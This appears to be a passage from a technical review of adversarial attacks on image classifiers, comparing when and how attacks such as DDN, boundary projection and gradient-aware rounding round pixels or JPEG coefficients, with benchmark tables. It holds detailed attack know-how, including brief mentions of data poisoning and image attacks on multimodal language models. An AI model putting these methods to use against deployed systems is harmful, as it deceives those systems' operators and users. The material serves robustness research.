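In 2016, Carlini and Wagner rounded only at the end of the attack, then used a search to repair images that were no longer adversarial after rounding. Pixel values stay fractional during the attack, so small changes can accumulate. However, the image being optimised is not the one that will be stored. The last hundred steps may make adjustments of a tenth of a grey level, which rounding then removes or magnifies.

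The same problem arises outside image classification. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) concerns attackers who tamper with the data a statistical model learns from, and who must choose whole-number weights. One family of its attacks searches over fractional weights and rounds at the end, while another takes whole-number steps guided by the gradient. If F is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, w the fractional solution and ŵ the rounded one, the damage from rounding has an upper limit:

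F(ŵ) − F(w) ≤ ∇F(w) · (ŵ − w) + (ξ/2) ‖ŵ − w‖²

The constant ξ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The first term depends on whether the rounding errors point with or against the gradient, and the last term depends only on their size. The inequality also holds for an image attack if the loss is smooth enough. For a 299 by 299 colour image, the n/12 formula gives ‖ŵ − w‖² ≈ 22,350, so the last term can be significant even when ξ is small.

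Final rounding does little harm when most pixels change by a large amount or already have whole-number values. Carlini and Wagner noted that it rarely affects FGSM's success at a budget of 25.5 grey levels. *GreedyPixel* (2025) examined 1,000 adversarial images from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with a limit of 4 grey levels per pixel. In these images, 70% of the pixel changes were exactly at the limit, and rounding does not alter those changes. The timing of rounding matters most for attacks that try to minimise L2 distortion, because they make many small, unequal changes.

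### Continuing from the rounded image

Overwriting carries only whole grey levels from one step to the next, which is why two of the three pixels in the toy network never changed. If every change in a step is smaller than half a grey level, the image stays the same. The next gradient is then identical to the last one, so an attack with a fixed step length repeats the same step until it runs out of time.

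Overwriting also has the advantage that later steps can correct for rounding. Suppose a step raises a pixel by 0.6 and rounding turns this into 1. The attack computes its next gradient with the pixel at 1, so if the extra 0.4 works against the attack, later steps can correct it.

The harm from overwriting therefore depends on the length of the steps. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) describes an attack that queries the target network because it has no access to the network's gradient. Rounding to the nearest grey level after every update only slightly increased the average L2 distortion and the number of queries.

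### Keeping the working copy fractional

Iterative LOTS also rounds after every step, but uses the rounded image only to test for success. PGD-Imp, the attack with growing sign steps, does the same. Both take the next step from the unrounded image, so rounding doesn't undo any of their changes to the pixels.

An attack that keeps a separate working copy never rounds that copy, so the copy follows the same path as it would if the attack rounded only at the end. The two attacks differ only in when they stop or which image along the path they return. Keeping the working copy separate gives the attack a chance to produce a valid adversarial image at every step, instead of only at the last one.

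The drawback is that the gradient contains no information about the rounding error. If a pixel is 0.6 above its original value in the working copy and 1 above it in the output image, the gradient describes the classifier's behaviour at 0.6. The attack can't correct the extra 0.4 directly, so it has to keep changing the working copy until the output image passes the test, which may add distortion.

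### DDN: one rule for direction, another for size

The best-known attack that rounds at every step is decoupling direction and norm (DDN), which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues presented in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2019). Carlini and Wagner's attack combines distortion and misclassification in one loss and has to search for the right balance between them. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best balance differed between images by a factor of up to 65,536. DDN avoids this search by using the gradient only for the direction of the perturbation and setting its size with a separate rule.

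Each step has four parts:

1. Divide the gradient by its L2 norm and take a step of length α. On the 0 to 1 scale, α falls from 1 at the start to 0.01 at the end.
2. If the current image already fools the classifier, shrink the permitted radius by 5%. If not, enlarge it by 5%.
3. Stretch or shrink the whole perturbation so that its L2 norm equals the radius. This places the image on a sphere around the original.
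4. Clip the pixels to the permitted range and round them.

Near the class boundary, DDN's radius tends to alternate between growing and shrinking. Each pair of these steps multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it shrinks slightly and the search becomes finer. At the end, DDN returns the successful image with the lowest distortion.

Rony and colleagues chose a 5% adjustment to the radius with rounding in mind. The smallest possible change to a valid image moves one pixel value by one grey level. A change to one pixel value of just below 1.5 grey levels rounds to 1, so the radius must be able to fall from its initial 255 grey levels to about 1.5. A hundred reductions of 5% bring it to 1.51.

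Rounding interferes with this control of the perturbation's size. Suppose the perturbation after a gradient step is (3.2, −1.6, 0.8) grey levels and the radius is 3. Rescaling gives (2.62, −1.31, 0.65), and rounding gives (3, −1, 1), whose norm is 3.32. Rounding alone has increased the norm by 11%, which is more than the intended 5% change in DDN.

A perturbation made only of one-level changes has a different problem. Suppose the late gradient steps are too weak to affect it, and the attack succeeds every time. After 13 reductions, rescaling shrinks each change from 1 to 0.51, which rounds back to 1, so the perturbation stays the same. The fourteenth reduction gives 0.49, which rounds to 0, so the entire perturbation disappears. In practice the gradient steps differ between pixels, so the changes would disappear at different times, and DDN would still return its best earlier image.

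DDN probably belongs with the attacks that overwrite, but its paper's description and pseudocode differ. In the description, Rony and colleagues take each step from the current image, which they have just rounded. The pseudocode instead adds the steps to a running total that it never rounds, and computes the gradient at the rounded image. That version would keep the fractions, and its gradient would also reflect the rounding error. Both later papers that compare DDN with other attacks, by Zhang and colleagues and by Bonnet and colleagues, describe it as continuing from the current image.

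### What extra steps buy

Tests by Rony and colleagues of untargeted attacks on Inception V3, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, show how quickly the returns diminish. L2 distances are calculated with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Success | Mean L2 | Time for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 100 | 99.6% | 0.383 | 10 minutes |
| DDN | 300 | 100% | 0.375 | 30 minutes |
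| DDN | 1,000 | 100% | 0.362 | 99 minutes |
| Carlini and Wagner, short run | 48 on average | 100% | 0.986 | 5 minutes |
| Carlini and Wagner, full search | 21,309 on average | 100% | 0.469 | 35 hours |

Running DDN for ten times as many steps reduced its distortion by only 6%. The reduction was larger for targeted attacks. Their distortion fell from 1.03 to 0.84 averaged over 100 random target classes per image, and from 1.71 to 1.22 for the hardest target of each image.

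Bonnet and colleagues note with some surprise that DDN produced valid images, while the attacks it was compared with could leave pixels at fractional values. DDN therefore beat them on ImageNet despite a stricter constraint. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's full search was slightly better, with a distortion of 1.40 against 1.42 for DDN's longest run.

A mean L2 of 0.383 is 98 grey levels. Every changed value in a valid image moves by at least one level, so a perturbation of this size can alter at most about 9,500 of the 268,203 values, or 3.6%. Rounding would remove most of a perturbation of the same size spread thinly over the whole image. Rounding during the attack forces DDN to concentrate its changes on pixels where a full level is worthwhile.

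### Boundary projection: reach the boundary, then follow it

Zhang and colleagues observed that attacks such as DDN waste steps by crossing back and forth over the class boundary. Their attack, boundary projection (BP), crosses the boundary quickly and then moves along it towards the original image.

The first stage takes normalised gradient steps until the label changes. On the 0 to 1 scale, the first step has length 1.4, and later steps lengthen towards 2. On ImageNet, this stage used an average of 3 of the 20 total steps.

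The remaining steps reduce the distortion. BP splits the perturbation into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. To a first approximation, only the part along the gradient changes the loss, so BP can shrink the other part while keeping the image misclassified. For example, suppose the perturbation measures 3 grey levels along the gradient and 4 across it, for a total length of 5. To reduce the total to 4, BP keeps the 3 and shrinks the 4 to √(4² − 3²) = 2.65. If the part along the gradient already exceeds the target length, BP removes the other part entirely.

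The classifier's real boundary is curved, so a step like this can carry the image back into its true class. BP then moves straight along the gradient, in the direction that makes the true class less likely, until the distortion reaches a slightly larger target. In the example, a target of 5 would lengthen the distortion's component along the gradient from 3 to √(5² − 2.65²) = 4.24. A factor that rises from 0.7 to nearly 1 sets all these targets, so the adjustments shrink as the attack proceeds.

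Small adjustments are exactly what rounding destroys, so BP has a rounding rule for each situation.

When the image is adversarial, BP searches for a step multiplier that gives the rounded image the intended distortion. Suppose the planned changes to three pixels are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. Ordinary rounding reduces them all to zero. With a multiplier of 1.5, they become 0.6, 0.45 and −0.3, so the first pixel changes by one level after rounding. As the multiplier increases, the pixels with the largest planned changes are the first to change. If rounding would exaggerate the step instead, the search can choose a multiplier below 1. The search only rounds and measures images, so it needs no further gradients.

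When the image has fallen back into its true class, BP only enforces a minimum step length of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 25.5 grey levels, stretching any shorter step to that length. Zhang and colleagues intend this to keep rounding from cancelling the step.

The minimum step of 25.5 grey levels is small when spread over a 299 by 299 colour image, amounting to a root-mean-square change of 0.049 per value. A change survives rounding only if it exceeds half a grey level, which requires a gradient component more than ten times the root-mean-square component. If the components followed a bell curve, none would be likely to be that large, and rounding would still erase the step. The rule can work only because real gradients are often much more uneven.

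BP computes its step from a gradient that is accurate near the current image. If either rule has to lengthen that step considerably, the image may end up where the gradient is no longer accurate.

### BP with three ways of rounding

To test how much the rounding rules mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three versions of BP on 1,000 ImageNet images, again with Inception V3. All three succeeded on 100% of the images. The table gives the mean L2 distortion on the 0 to 1 scale.

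| When BP rounds | 20 gradient computations | 100 gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| At every step | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| At every step, with adapted steps | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rounding often is key, because later steps can then compensate for the rounding error. Adapting the steps reduced distortion by a further 15% with 20 computations and 12% with 100. Extra steps can partly replace the adaptation, since 100 ordinary steps worked better than 20 adapted ones.

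The figures for final rounding are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Without any rounding, BP's mean distortion after 20 computations was 0.20. Rounding would raise this only to about 0.62 even under the n/12 approximation, which overstates the effect of rounding on small perturbations. The more accurate calculation by Zhang and colleagues predicts that rounding would erase almost all of such a perturbation, so the attack should fail. With final rounding, however, the mean distortion was 1.44 and every attack succeeded.

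Zhang and colleagues do not explain this. This version may have fallen back on an image from before the refinement whenever rounding spoiled the final one, since BP's first step is already 1.4 long. If so, the gap between 1.44 and 0.41 would mostly reflect the loss of the refinement stage. The gap between 0.41 and 0.35 is easier to interpret, because those versions differ only in how they adapt the step.

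### The benchmark against PGD, Carlini and Wagner, and DDN

Zhang and colleagues then compared BP, using adapted steps, with other attacks. They used a small network for MNIST, a nine-layer one for CIFAR-10 and Inception V3 for ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner's attack and the L2 version of PGD rounded at the end, while DDN and BP rounded throughout. For PGD, the researchers tried several distortion budgets on each image and kept the best result, so it took several times as many steps as shown. Each cell gives the mean L2 distortion of the successful images, with the success rate in brackets.

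| Attack | Steps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 20 | 1.80 (100%) | 0.66 (100%) | 3.63 (63%) |
| PGD | 100 | 1.74 (100%) | 0.60 (100%) | 1.85 (100%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 5 runs of 20 | 1.94 (100%) | 0.56 (99%) | 1.70 (100%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1 run of 100 | 1.90 (98%) | 0.38 (87%) | 2.57 (97%) |
| DDN | 20 | 1.40 (82%) | 0.63 (100%) | 1.18 (99%) |
| DDN | 100 | 1.41 (100%) | 0.21 (100%) | 0.43 (100%) |
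| BP | 20 | 1.45 (100%) | 0.49 (97%) | 0.35 (100%) |
| BP | 100 | 1.37 (100%) | 0.30 (97%) | 0.28 (100%) |

On ImageNet, the attacks that rounded throughout did much better than those that didn't. With 100 steps, DDN fooled the network on 97% of the images at a distortion of 1 or less, and BP did so on all of them. Carlini and Wagner's attack and PGD almost never did. BP also needed the fewest steps, which matters when developers train a network on adversarial images, because they have to keep generating new ones.

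Part of BP's lead at 20 steps comes from DDN's settings. Zhang and colleagues kept the default radius change of 5%, which Rony and colleagues had chosen for 100 steps. The first step always enlarges the radius, because the original image is not adversarial, so even 19 successes in a row only shrink it to 0.40. BP's average distortion was lower than that. Carlini and Wagner's attack also had too few steps to perform well, since it normally takes thousands.

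With 100 steps on CIFAR-10, DDN beat BP, and rounding seems to be the reason. Zhang and colleagues repeated the benchmark without it:

| Attack, 100 steps | CIFAR-10, unrounded → rounded | ImageNet, unrounded → rounded |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.28 → 0.43 |
| BP | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.16 → 0.28 |

Without rounding, BP had the lower distortion on both collections. CIFAR-10 images are small and the changes per pixel are fairly large, so the n/12 formula should be accurate there. It correctly predicts a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 for DDN. For BP it predicts a rise from 0.18 to 0.19, but the distortion reached 0.30. Rounding one finished image can't account for the excess, which suggests that rounding at every step pushed BP off its path along the boundary, despite the adapted steps. DDN follows a cruder path, and rounding seems to have disrupted it less.

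Bonnet and colleagues' results suggest that rounding often doesn't always help. They gave each attack 100 gradient computations per image on two versions of ResNet-50, an ordinary one and one trained to resist attacks. DDN, which rounded at every step, did worse than PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which rounded once at the end. On the ordinary network, DDN did worse even than iterated sign steps.

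However, the attacks that rounded at the end used gradient-aware rounding, while DDN rounded to the nearest integer. DDN also had to split its 100 computations between two step sizes, leaving 50 steps for each. The experiment shows that an attack can round late and still produce good valid images if it rounds carefully, but because of these differences it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Bonnet and colleagues attribute DDN's poor result to rounding, which can disrupt its schedule for the radius.

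### Consequences for step-and-adjust attacks

BP's results support one feature of iterative LOTS, its check for success on a valid image after every step. DDN and both overwriting versions of BP also make this check.

Zhang and colleagues attribute BP's results to computing gradients at the rounded image, which lets later steps compensate for rounding. This explanation applies less easily to iterative LOTS, because Rozsa and colleagues compute gradients at the fractional working copy, where there is no rounding error to correct. Iterative LOTS preserves small changes that BP would lose but lacks the feedback that Zhang and colleagues consider decisive, and the benchmark can't show which matters more.

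Peak scaling partly serves the same purpose as BP's minimum step. It always moves the most affected pixel by one grey level, so unless that pixel is already at 0 or 255, rounding cannot cancel the whole step, even in an attack that overwrites its working copy with the rounded image. BP's minimum applies to the total length of the step, so it does not guarantee that any single pixel moves by a full grey level.

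DDN and BP use extra steps to reduce distortion after they have succeeded, but iterative LOTS stops at its first success, so a long run means the target was hard to reach. Rozsa and colleagues report that, in their experience, runs of more than 500 steps produce highly visible changes. Allowing iterative LOTS more steps would raise its success rate but would not make its successful images any closer to the originals.

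No published study, including work from 2025 and 2026, seems to compare keeping a separate fractional working copy with overwriting it with the rounded image. BP never kept a fractional copy alongside the rounded image. A version that did would follow the unrounded path, which reached a mean distortion of 0.20 in 20 steps, and could return the best valid image found along the way. It would do at least as well as rounding the last image on that path, but whether it would beat the 0.35 reached with the adapted steps is unknown.

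Building this version would require choosing whether BP uses the label of the working copy or that of the output image, a choice that iterative LOTS doesn't require. At every step, BP checks whether the image is across the boundary, then reduces the distortion if it is and increases it if it isn't. Near the boundary, the working copy and the output image will often have different labels. If BP used the working copy's label, it might keep reducing distortion although no valid image had succeeded. If it used the output image's label, it would be combining that label with the working copy's geometry.

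## Choosing the direction in which each pixel is rounded

A pixel value of 120.4 is nearest to 120, but rounding it up to 121 is better if the attack depends on that pixel being brighter. Each fractional value can be rounded up or down, so an image with n fractional values can be rounded to 2ⁿ different images. For a 299 by 299 colour image, that number can have more than 80,000 digits. Gradient-aware rounding selects one of these images by estimating how each rounding choice affects the classifier.

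### Greedy repair, one pixel at a time

The earliest of these methods is Carlini and Wagner's greedy repair search. After ordinary rounding, it changes one pixel value at a time, looking for the best single change at each step, until the image regains its wrong label. They report that the search never failed in their attacks.

In a further test on 200 MNIST digits, Bu and colleagues found that the repair raised the success rate after rounding from 88% to 100% for untargeted attacks and from 75% to 100% for targeted ones. They could not test the repair on ImageNet because the version with the repair handled only MNIST.

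A simple greedy search requires a lot of computation on ImageNet pictures because of their size. If the search tries every pixel value one level up and one level down before choosing a change, each change takes up to 1,568 forward passes for an MNIST digit and up to 536,406 for a 299 by 299 colour image. Ranking the pixels by their gradients would require far less computation.

### A rule that decides each pixel separately

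Bonnet and colleagues rank all the pixels with a single gradient. Their method starts from the working copy that an attack has produced, whether or not that copy fools the classifier. The loss is the probability of the true class minus that of a rival class, the most probable wrong class for the working copy. If the loss is negative, the classifier gives the rival a higher probability than the true class, and the attack has succeeded.

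The method looks for the valid image that minimises

squared distortion + λ · loss

where λ is zero or greater and sets how much extra distortion is acceptable for a given reduction in the loss. Finding the exact minimum could require testing all 2ⁿ images, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Bonnet and colleagues therefore replace the loss with a linear estimate, the loss of the working copy plus each pixel's gradient times its rounding error. Both parts of the formula are then sums over pixels, so the method can decide each pixel separately.

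Let u be the change to a pixel before rounding, g its gradient, and c the value of u rounded up. Rounding up gives a change of c, and rounding down gives c − 1. The squared distortion of the first option exceeds that of the second by c² − (c − 1)² = 2c − 1, and its estimated loss is higher by g. Rounding up is therefore at least as good if 2c − 1 + λg is zero or less, which is the same as

1 − 2c ≥ λg

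The size of the fraction doesn't matter. Changes of 0.1 and 0.9 can both be rounded to 0 or 1, so the rule treats them alike if their gradients are equal. Nearest-integer rounding would round 0.1 to 0 and 0.9 to 1, because it minimises the distance from the working copy instead of the distance from the original.

With λ = 0, only distortion counts, so every pixel rounds towards its original value. This restores the original image if no pixel has moved by a full grey level. As λ grows without limit, only the gradient's sign counts, so pixels with a negative gradient round up and those with a positive gradient round down.

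### Three pixels worked by hand

Suppose an attack has changed three pixels by 0.4, −0.3 and 0.8 grey levels, and the working copy has a loss of −0.010, which puts it just past the boundary. The gradients are measured per grey level.

| Pixel | Change | Options | Gradient | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 or 1 | −0.04 | up if −1 ≥ −0.04λ | 1 once λ reaches 25 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −1 or 0 | 0.02 | up if 1 ≥ 0.02λ | −1 once λ exceeds 50 |
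| 3 | 0.8 | 0 or 1 | 0.01 | up if −1 ≥ 0.01λ | always 0 |

The attack brightened pixel 3, but according to the gradient at the working copy, darkening it would now lower the loss. Rounding down also gives less distortion than rounding up, so the attack rounds pixel 3 down for every λ. For each of the other two pixels, one option gives less distortion and the other gives a lower loss. The next table compares the possible output images, using the linear estimate for their losses.

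| Rounding | Changes | L2 distortion | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.4, −0.3, 0.8) | 0.94 | −0.010 |
| Nearest integer | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | +0.014 |
| λ below 25 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | +0.004 |
| λ from 25 to 50 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | −0.036 |
| λ above 50 | (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | −0.056 |

Nearest-integer rounding keeps the change to pixel 3, which has the largest fraction but works against the attack, and discards the change to pixel 1, which matters most. The rule with λ = 25 does the reverse, producing an image that has the same distortion and fools the classifier.

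The values 25 and 50 are the points at which a pixel switches. Bonnet and colleagues calculate them as

r = (1 − 2c)/g

This is the ratio of the extra squared distortion to the resulting reduction in loss. A pixel that has moved by 1.4 can be rounded to a move of 1 or 2, and choosing 2 adds 4 − 1 = 3 to the squared distortion. Its ratio is therefore three times that of pixel 1 if the gradients are equal.

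A pixel rounds towards the original when λ is below the pixel's threshold, and in the direction that lowers the loss when λ is above it. Bonnet and colleagues instead write that a pixel rounds up when r is greater than λ and down otherwise. Their rule is correct for pixel 2 but wrong for pixel 1, whose gradient is negative, because dividing their inequality by a negative number reverses it.

### Finding the smallest λ that works

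The best λ is the smallest one whose output image fools the classifier, since any larger value adds distortion. The method only needs to consider the values of λ at which the image can change. It sorts these values and runs a binary search. It tests the middle one, continues in the lower half of the list if the image fools the classifier and in the upper half if not, and repeats this until one value remains.

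About three quarters of the pixels in the experiments had a threshold at which their rounding direction changes. A 299 by 299 colour image therefore has roughly 200,000 candidate thresholds, which a binary search can narrow to one in 18 tests. Each test is one forward pass through the network. Computing the thresholds requires one gradient, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

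Bonnet and colleagues found that the linear estimate was often poor for ordinary networks, so they use it only to rank the pixels, not to replace testing each candidate image on the network itself. The estimate was much better for a network trained to resist attacks, perhaps because that network's gradients are small.

Binary search finds the smallest successful λ only if every larger λ also succeeds. The linear estimate meets this condition because it never rises as λ increases, but the real loss can rise again when thousands of pixels switch together. The search may then return a larger λ than necessary, or none at all. Greedy repair is less prone to this problem because it can check the classifier after every change.

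### How well the rule preserves weak attacks

Bonnet and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three classifiers: ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50, and a ResNet-50 trained on PGD images to resist attacks. For each attack, they plotted the share of images on which it fooled the classifier against the RMS change per pixel value.

They first attacked ResNet-18 with FGSM at budgets of up to one grey level, where each pixel value can only stay the same or change by one level. Setting λ to zero or rounding to the nearest integer gave almost no successes until the RMS change reached one grey level. With the best λ for each image, the rounded attack did as well as the unrounded one, and at an RMS change of 0.4 grey levels its success rate was 10 percentage points higher than the unrounded attack's.

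Rounding alone can't normally improve an attack, but this rule also computes a second gradient at the attacked image, chooses which pixels get a full level, and checks up to 18 candidates. Part of the gain probably comes from this extra search.

More surprisingly, most successes with an infinite λ had an RMS change of about 0.7 grey levels, or 1/√2, which means that half of the pixels had gone back to their original values. A pixel goes back when the gradient at the attacked image has the opposite sign to the one FGSM used. The two gradients' signs therefore differed at about half of the pixels, as often as random signs would. The rounding step uses a different loss from the attack, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, a gradient's signs at one image seem to be an unreliable guide to its signs at a nearby image.

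The stronger attacks on ResNet-18 were iterated sign steps, the L2 version of PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their perturbations were so small that rounding to the nearest integer ruined them. The rule restored almost all of their success at slightly higher distortion. It also nearly removed the differences between them, perhaps because the final choice of pixels matters more than how an attack reaches it. On ResNet-50, FGSM without rounding needed a change of more than one grey level to fool 90% of the images. With the rule, it passed 90% at an RMS change of 0.5.

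After PGD, only 4.5% of pixels had to be rounded away from their original values on ResNet-18, and 3.7% on ResNet-50. On the resistant network the share was 16.7%. If every change was below one grey level, the pixels rounded away are the only ones that differ from the original photograph. Changing 3.7% of pixels by one level gives an RMS change of only 0.19 grey levels.

That network also required far larger perturbations. Its plots extend to 14 grey levels, while those for ResNet-18 extend to only one grey level. Rounding matters less at that size, and the rule preserved or improved each attack. FGSM's curve rose in jumps because there is no rounding direction to choose when the budget is a whole number.

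### Four photographs saved as PNG files

The table shows the difference on four individual photographs that Bonnet and colleagues attacked with PGD and saved as PNG files. Each cell gives the RMS change in grey levels and the label the classifier assigned.

| Photograph | ResNet-50, nearest integer | ResNet-50, best λ | Resistant network, nearest integer | Resistant network, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
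| Street sign | 0.23, street sign | 0.32, doormat | 7.16, street sign | 6.91, doormat |
| Baseball | 0.31, baseball | 0.51, golf ball | 9.84, baseball | 9.68, golf ball |
| Zebra | 0.33, zebra | 0.42, spiral | 9.09, spiral | 8.79, spiral |
| School bus | 0.33, school bus | 0.45, trolley | 12.06, school bus | 11.82, trolley |

The rule kept all eight images adversarial. On the ordinary network, it made the perturbation 27% to 65% larger. On the resistant network, the perturbation became slightly smaller because the rule rounded most pixels towards their original values, removing up to one grey level of unneeded change from each.

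The perturbations on the resistant network were still plainly visible, so minimising squared distortion doesn't necessarily hide an attack. In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) used methods from steganography, the hiding of messages in images, to make perturbations hard to detect both by eye and by statistical tests.

### The rule inside DDN

Bonnet and colleagues also used this rule during an attack, replacing nearest-integer rounding in DDN. At every step, they chose λ from the sorted list to match DDN's radius for the perturbation. They took the first value that gave a distortion above the radius if the previous image had failed to fool the classifier, and the last value that gave one below it if the image had succeeded.

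The search in this version needs no forward passes, because computing the distortion doesn't require the classifier. Ranking the pixels takes only one gradient.

Bonnet and colleagues compared three versions of DDN on the ordinary and the resistant ResNet-50. The original, which rounds to the nearest integer at every step, did worst. Running DDN without rounding and then applying gradient-aware rounding once at the end did better, and applying gradient-aware rounding at every step did best. Like Zhang and colleagues, they attribute the last improvement to later steps compensating for earlier rounding.

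This comparison tests timing more fairly than the one between DDN and other attacks, because the two better versions share the same attack and rounding rule. They still choose λ differently, one to match a radius and the other to keep the wrong label. The order of the three versions suggests that frequent rounding helps only if the rounding itself is good.

### Rounding by the gradient's sign alone

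*DMS* uses a simpler rule. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss at the finished working copy, then rounds each fractional pixel up if its gradient is positive and down if negative. In the paper's notation, this is the loss for the adversarial label, but raising that loss would undo the attack, so the rule makes sense only with the loss for the original label. Apart from the choice of loss, this is Bonnet and colleagues' rule with an infinite λ, although *DMS* presents gradient-guided rounding as new.

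If the rounded image fails, a repair stage raises every pixel value by one. It estimates which of these changes matter most using integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a straight path between two images, and keeps the top 20%. It then does the same with every pixel value lowered by one. If the two groups of changes don't overlap, the repair moves 40% of the pixel values by one level, an RMS change of about 0.63 grey levels.

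*DMS* tests both stages on 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the largest differences. The table shows the success rates on ImageNet after each kind of rounding.

| Network | Nearest integer | All down | All up | Gradient's sign | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 24.6% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
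| ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| VGG16 | 33.7% | 75.3% | 74.1% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Rounding every pixel down preserved about three times as many attacks as nearest-integer rounding on two of the networks, probably because most changes were smaller than half a level and nearest-integer rounding erased them. Rounding down erases a change of +0.2 but turns −0.2 into −1, so it keeps half of the attack and magnifies it. If half of the pixels had moved down slightly, the resulting RMS change would be about 0.7 grey levels.

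Rounding by the gradient's sign probably adds similar distortion. In Bonnet and colleagues' FGSM test, an infinite λ also produced RMS changes of about 0.7, while the best λ often succeeded with less. Success rates alone don't show this difference. *DMS* compares its method with the three fixed rules in the table but not with a rule that limits distortion, so it doesn't establish how much of the improvement an attacker could get while changing fewer pixels.

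The choice mattered less for other attacks. On Inception V3, nearest-integer rounding preserved 86.2% of the iterated sign attacks and 96.1% of the PGD attacks, and *DMS* raised both to 100%. When the images were tested on networks other than the one that supplied the gradient, *DMS* had the highest success rate in 1,710 of 1,728 comparisons, but by only about one percentage point on average. For example, iterated sign attacks made on Inception V3 fooled other networks 18.2% of the time with *DMS* and 17.4% with nearest-integer rounding.

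### Rounding frequencies for JPEG files

A valid image that still fools the model when saved as a PNG may not when saved as a JPEG, because the JPEG encoder rounds frequency coefficients rather than pixel values. It usually splits the image into a brightness channel and two colour channels, cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, and describes each block by 64 coefficients, ranging from the block's average to its finest pattern. It then divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to an integer.

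Rounding one coefficient now affects every pixel in its block. If the step size is 10, moving a coefficient by one step changes the block's 64 pixels by an L2 distance of 10 grey levels, or 1.25 per pixel (RMS). The steps are usually larger for high frequencies, where much of a small attack's perturbation often lies.

The pixel rule carries over because the frequency transform preserves Euclidean distance. Take a greyscale picture that starts as a JPEG and is saved again with the same table. For a coefficient with step size Q, let c be its change in steps, rounded up, and g the gradient with respect to the coefficient. Rounding up is then at least as good if

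Q(1 − 2c) ≥ λg

The penalty for switching a coefficient's rounding direction is proportional to Q, so a coefficient with a coarse step needs a stronger gradient to make the switch worthwhile. The image has as many coefficients as pixels, so a binary search would again need one gradient and about log₂ n forward passes.

In *On Generating JPEG Adversarial Images*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2021) proposed two methods of this kind. The fast method scores how important each coefficient is to the attack and applies gradient-guided rounding only to the important ones, which limits distortion. The iterative method adds a distortion measure to its loss. They report effective adversarial JPEG images with low distortion.

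In *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022) extended their rule to JPEG and added a limit on the L-infinity distortion. They found that rounding does not have to add distortion. Their JPEG images also pose a problem for defences that compress each input to remove adversarial perturbations, because the perturbation already consists of changes that JPEG can store.

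Another option is to perturb the JPEG coefficients from the start. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients* (Sielmann, 2023) does this, with separate control over each channel and frequency.

### Perturbations that tolerate rounding

Choosing the rounding directions works only if the attacker knows how the file will be stored. If a website recompresses the picture with a different quantization table, it rounds the values again, and the attacker no longer controls the directions. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have developed gradient-aware rounding further. Related recent studies instead design perturbations that tolerate rounding.

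*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) attacks language models that accept images, and reports that saving an attack image with 8 bits per value and reloading it could disrupt the attack. It therefore adds random noise at every optimisation step, with the same standard deviation as the rounding error. The image then has to work despite small errors in any direction, so rounding needs no extra model calls.

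*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) does something similar for compression. It protects photographs of people by adding perturbations that interfere with DreamBooth, which trains an image generator to depict a particular person. It computes gradients through a differentiable approximation of JPEG, which steers the perturbations towards frequencies that survive compression. At a quality setting of 50, the lowest frequencies kept about 80% to 90% of their strength, and the highest only 15% to 20%.

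This tolerance requires a larger perturbation. *MetaCloak-JPEG* changed 96.9% of the pixels, by 5.35 grey levels on average. Gradient-aware rounding of a PGD image for ResNet-50 moved fewer than 4% of the pixel values away from the original, but that image had to fool only one known network, with no changes to the file.

### Searching whole-number images directly

An attack that keeps pixel values as whole numbers throughout needs no rounding. BIM does this by using steps of one grey level, but it needs the network's gradient. Bu and colleagues developed a search called DFA that needs only the probabilities the classifier assigns to each class, so it also works on systems whose internals are secret.

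DFA starts with five random whole-number perturbations within a fixed budget, which is 10 grey levels for ImageNet. It then scores each perturbed image, with lower scores being better. An image that fools the classifier scores 0. Any other image scores 1 minus the probability of the target class or, in an untargeted attack, of the second most probable class.

In each round, DFA treats the two best perturbations as good examples and the other three as bad ones. To make a new perturbation, it copies a good one and picks 10 of its pixel values at random. If most of the bad examples have higher values than the good one at a chosen position, DFA lowers the upper limit there; otherwise, it raises the lower limit. It then draws a random whole number from the remaining range. After making three new perturbations, it keeps the best five of all eight.

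In one example, DFA changed the label of a flamingo photograph to "hook" after 388 rounds, or roughly 1,170 queries. To save queries on ImageNet, it searches for a perturbation of 100 by 100 points and enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

Bu and colleagues tested DFA on Inception V3 with 100 photographs. The table compares it with three other attacks that also lack access to the gradient. Success is measured after rounding for all four attacks, but the query counts for the other three are for their images before rounding.

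| Attack | Untargeted success | Queries | Targeted success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | 99% | 4,746 | 96% | 12,740 |
| GenAttack | 93% | 4,008 | 84% | 12,369 |
| NES-PGD | 77% | 4,741 | 47% | 13,421 |
| AutoZOOM | 57% | 2,224 | 43% | 14,322 |

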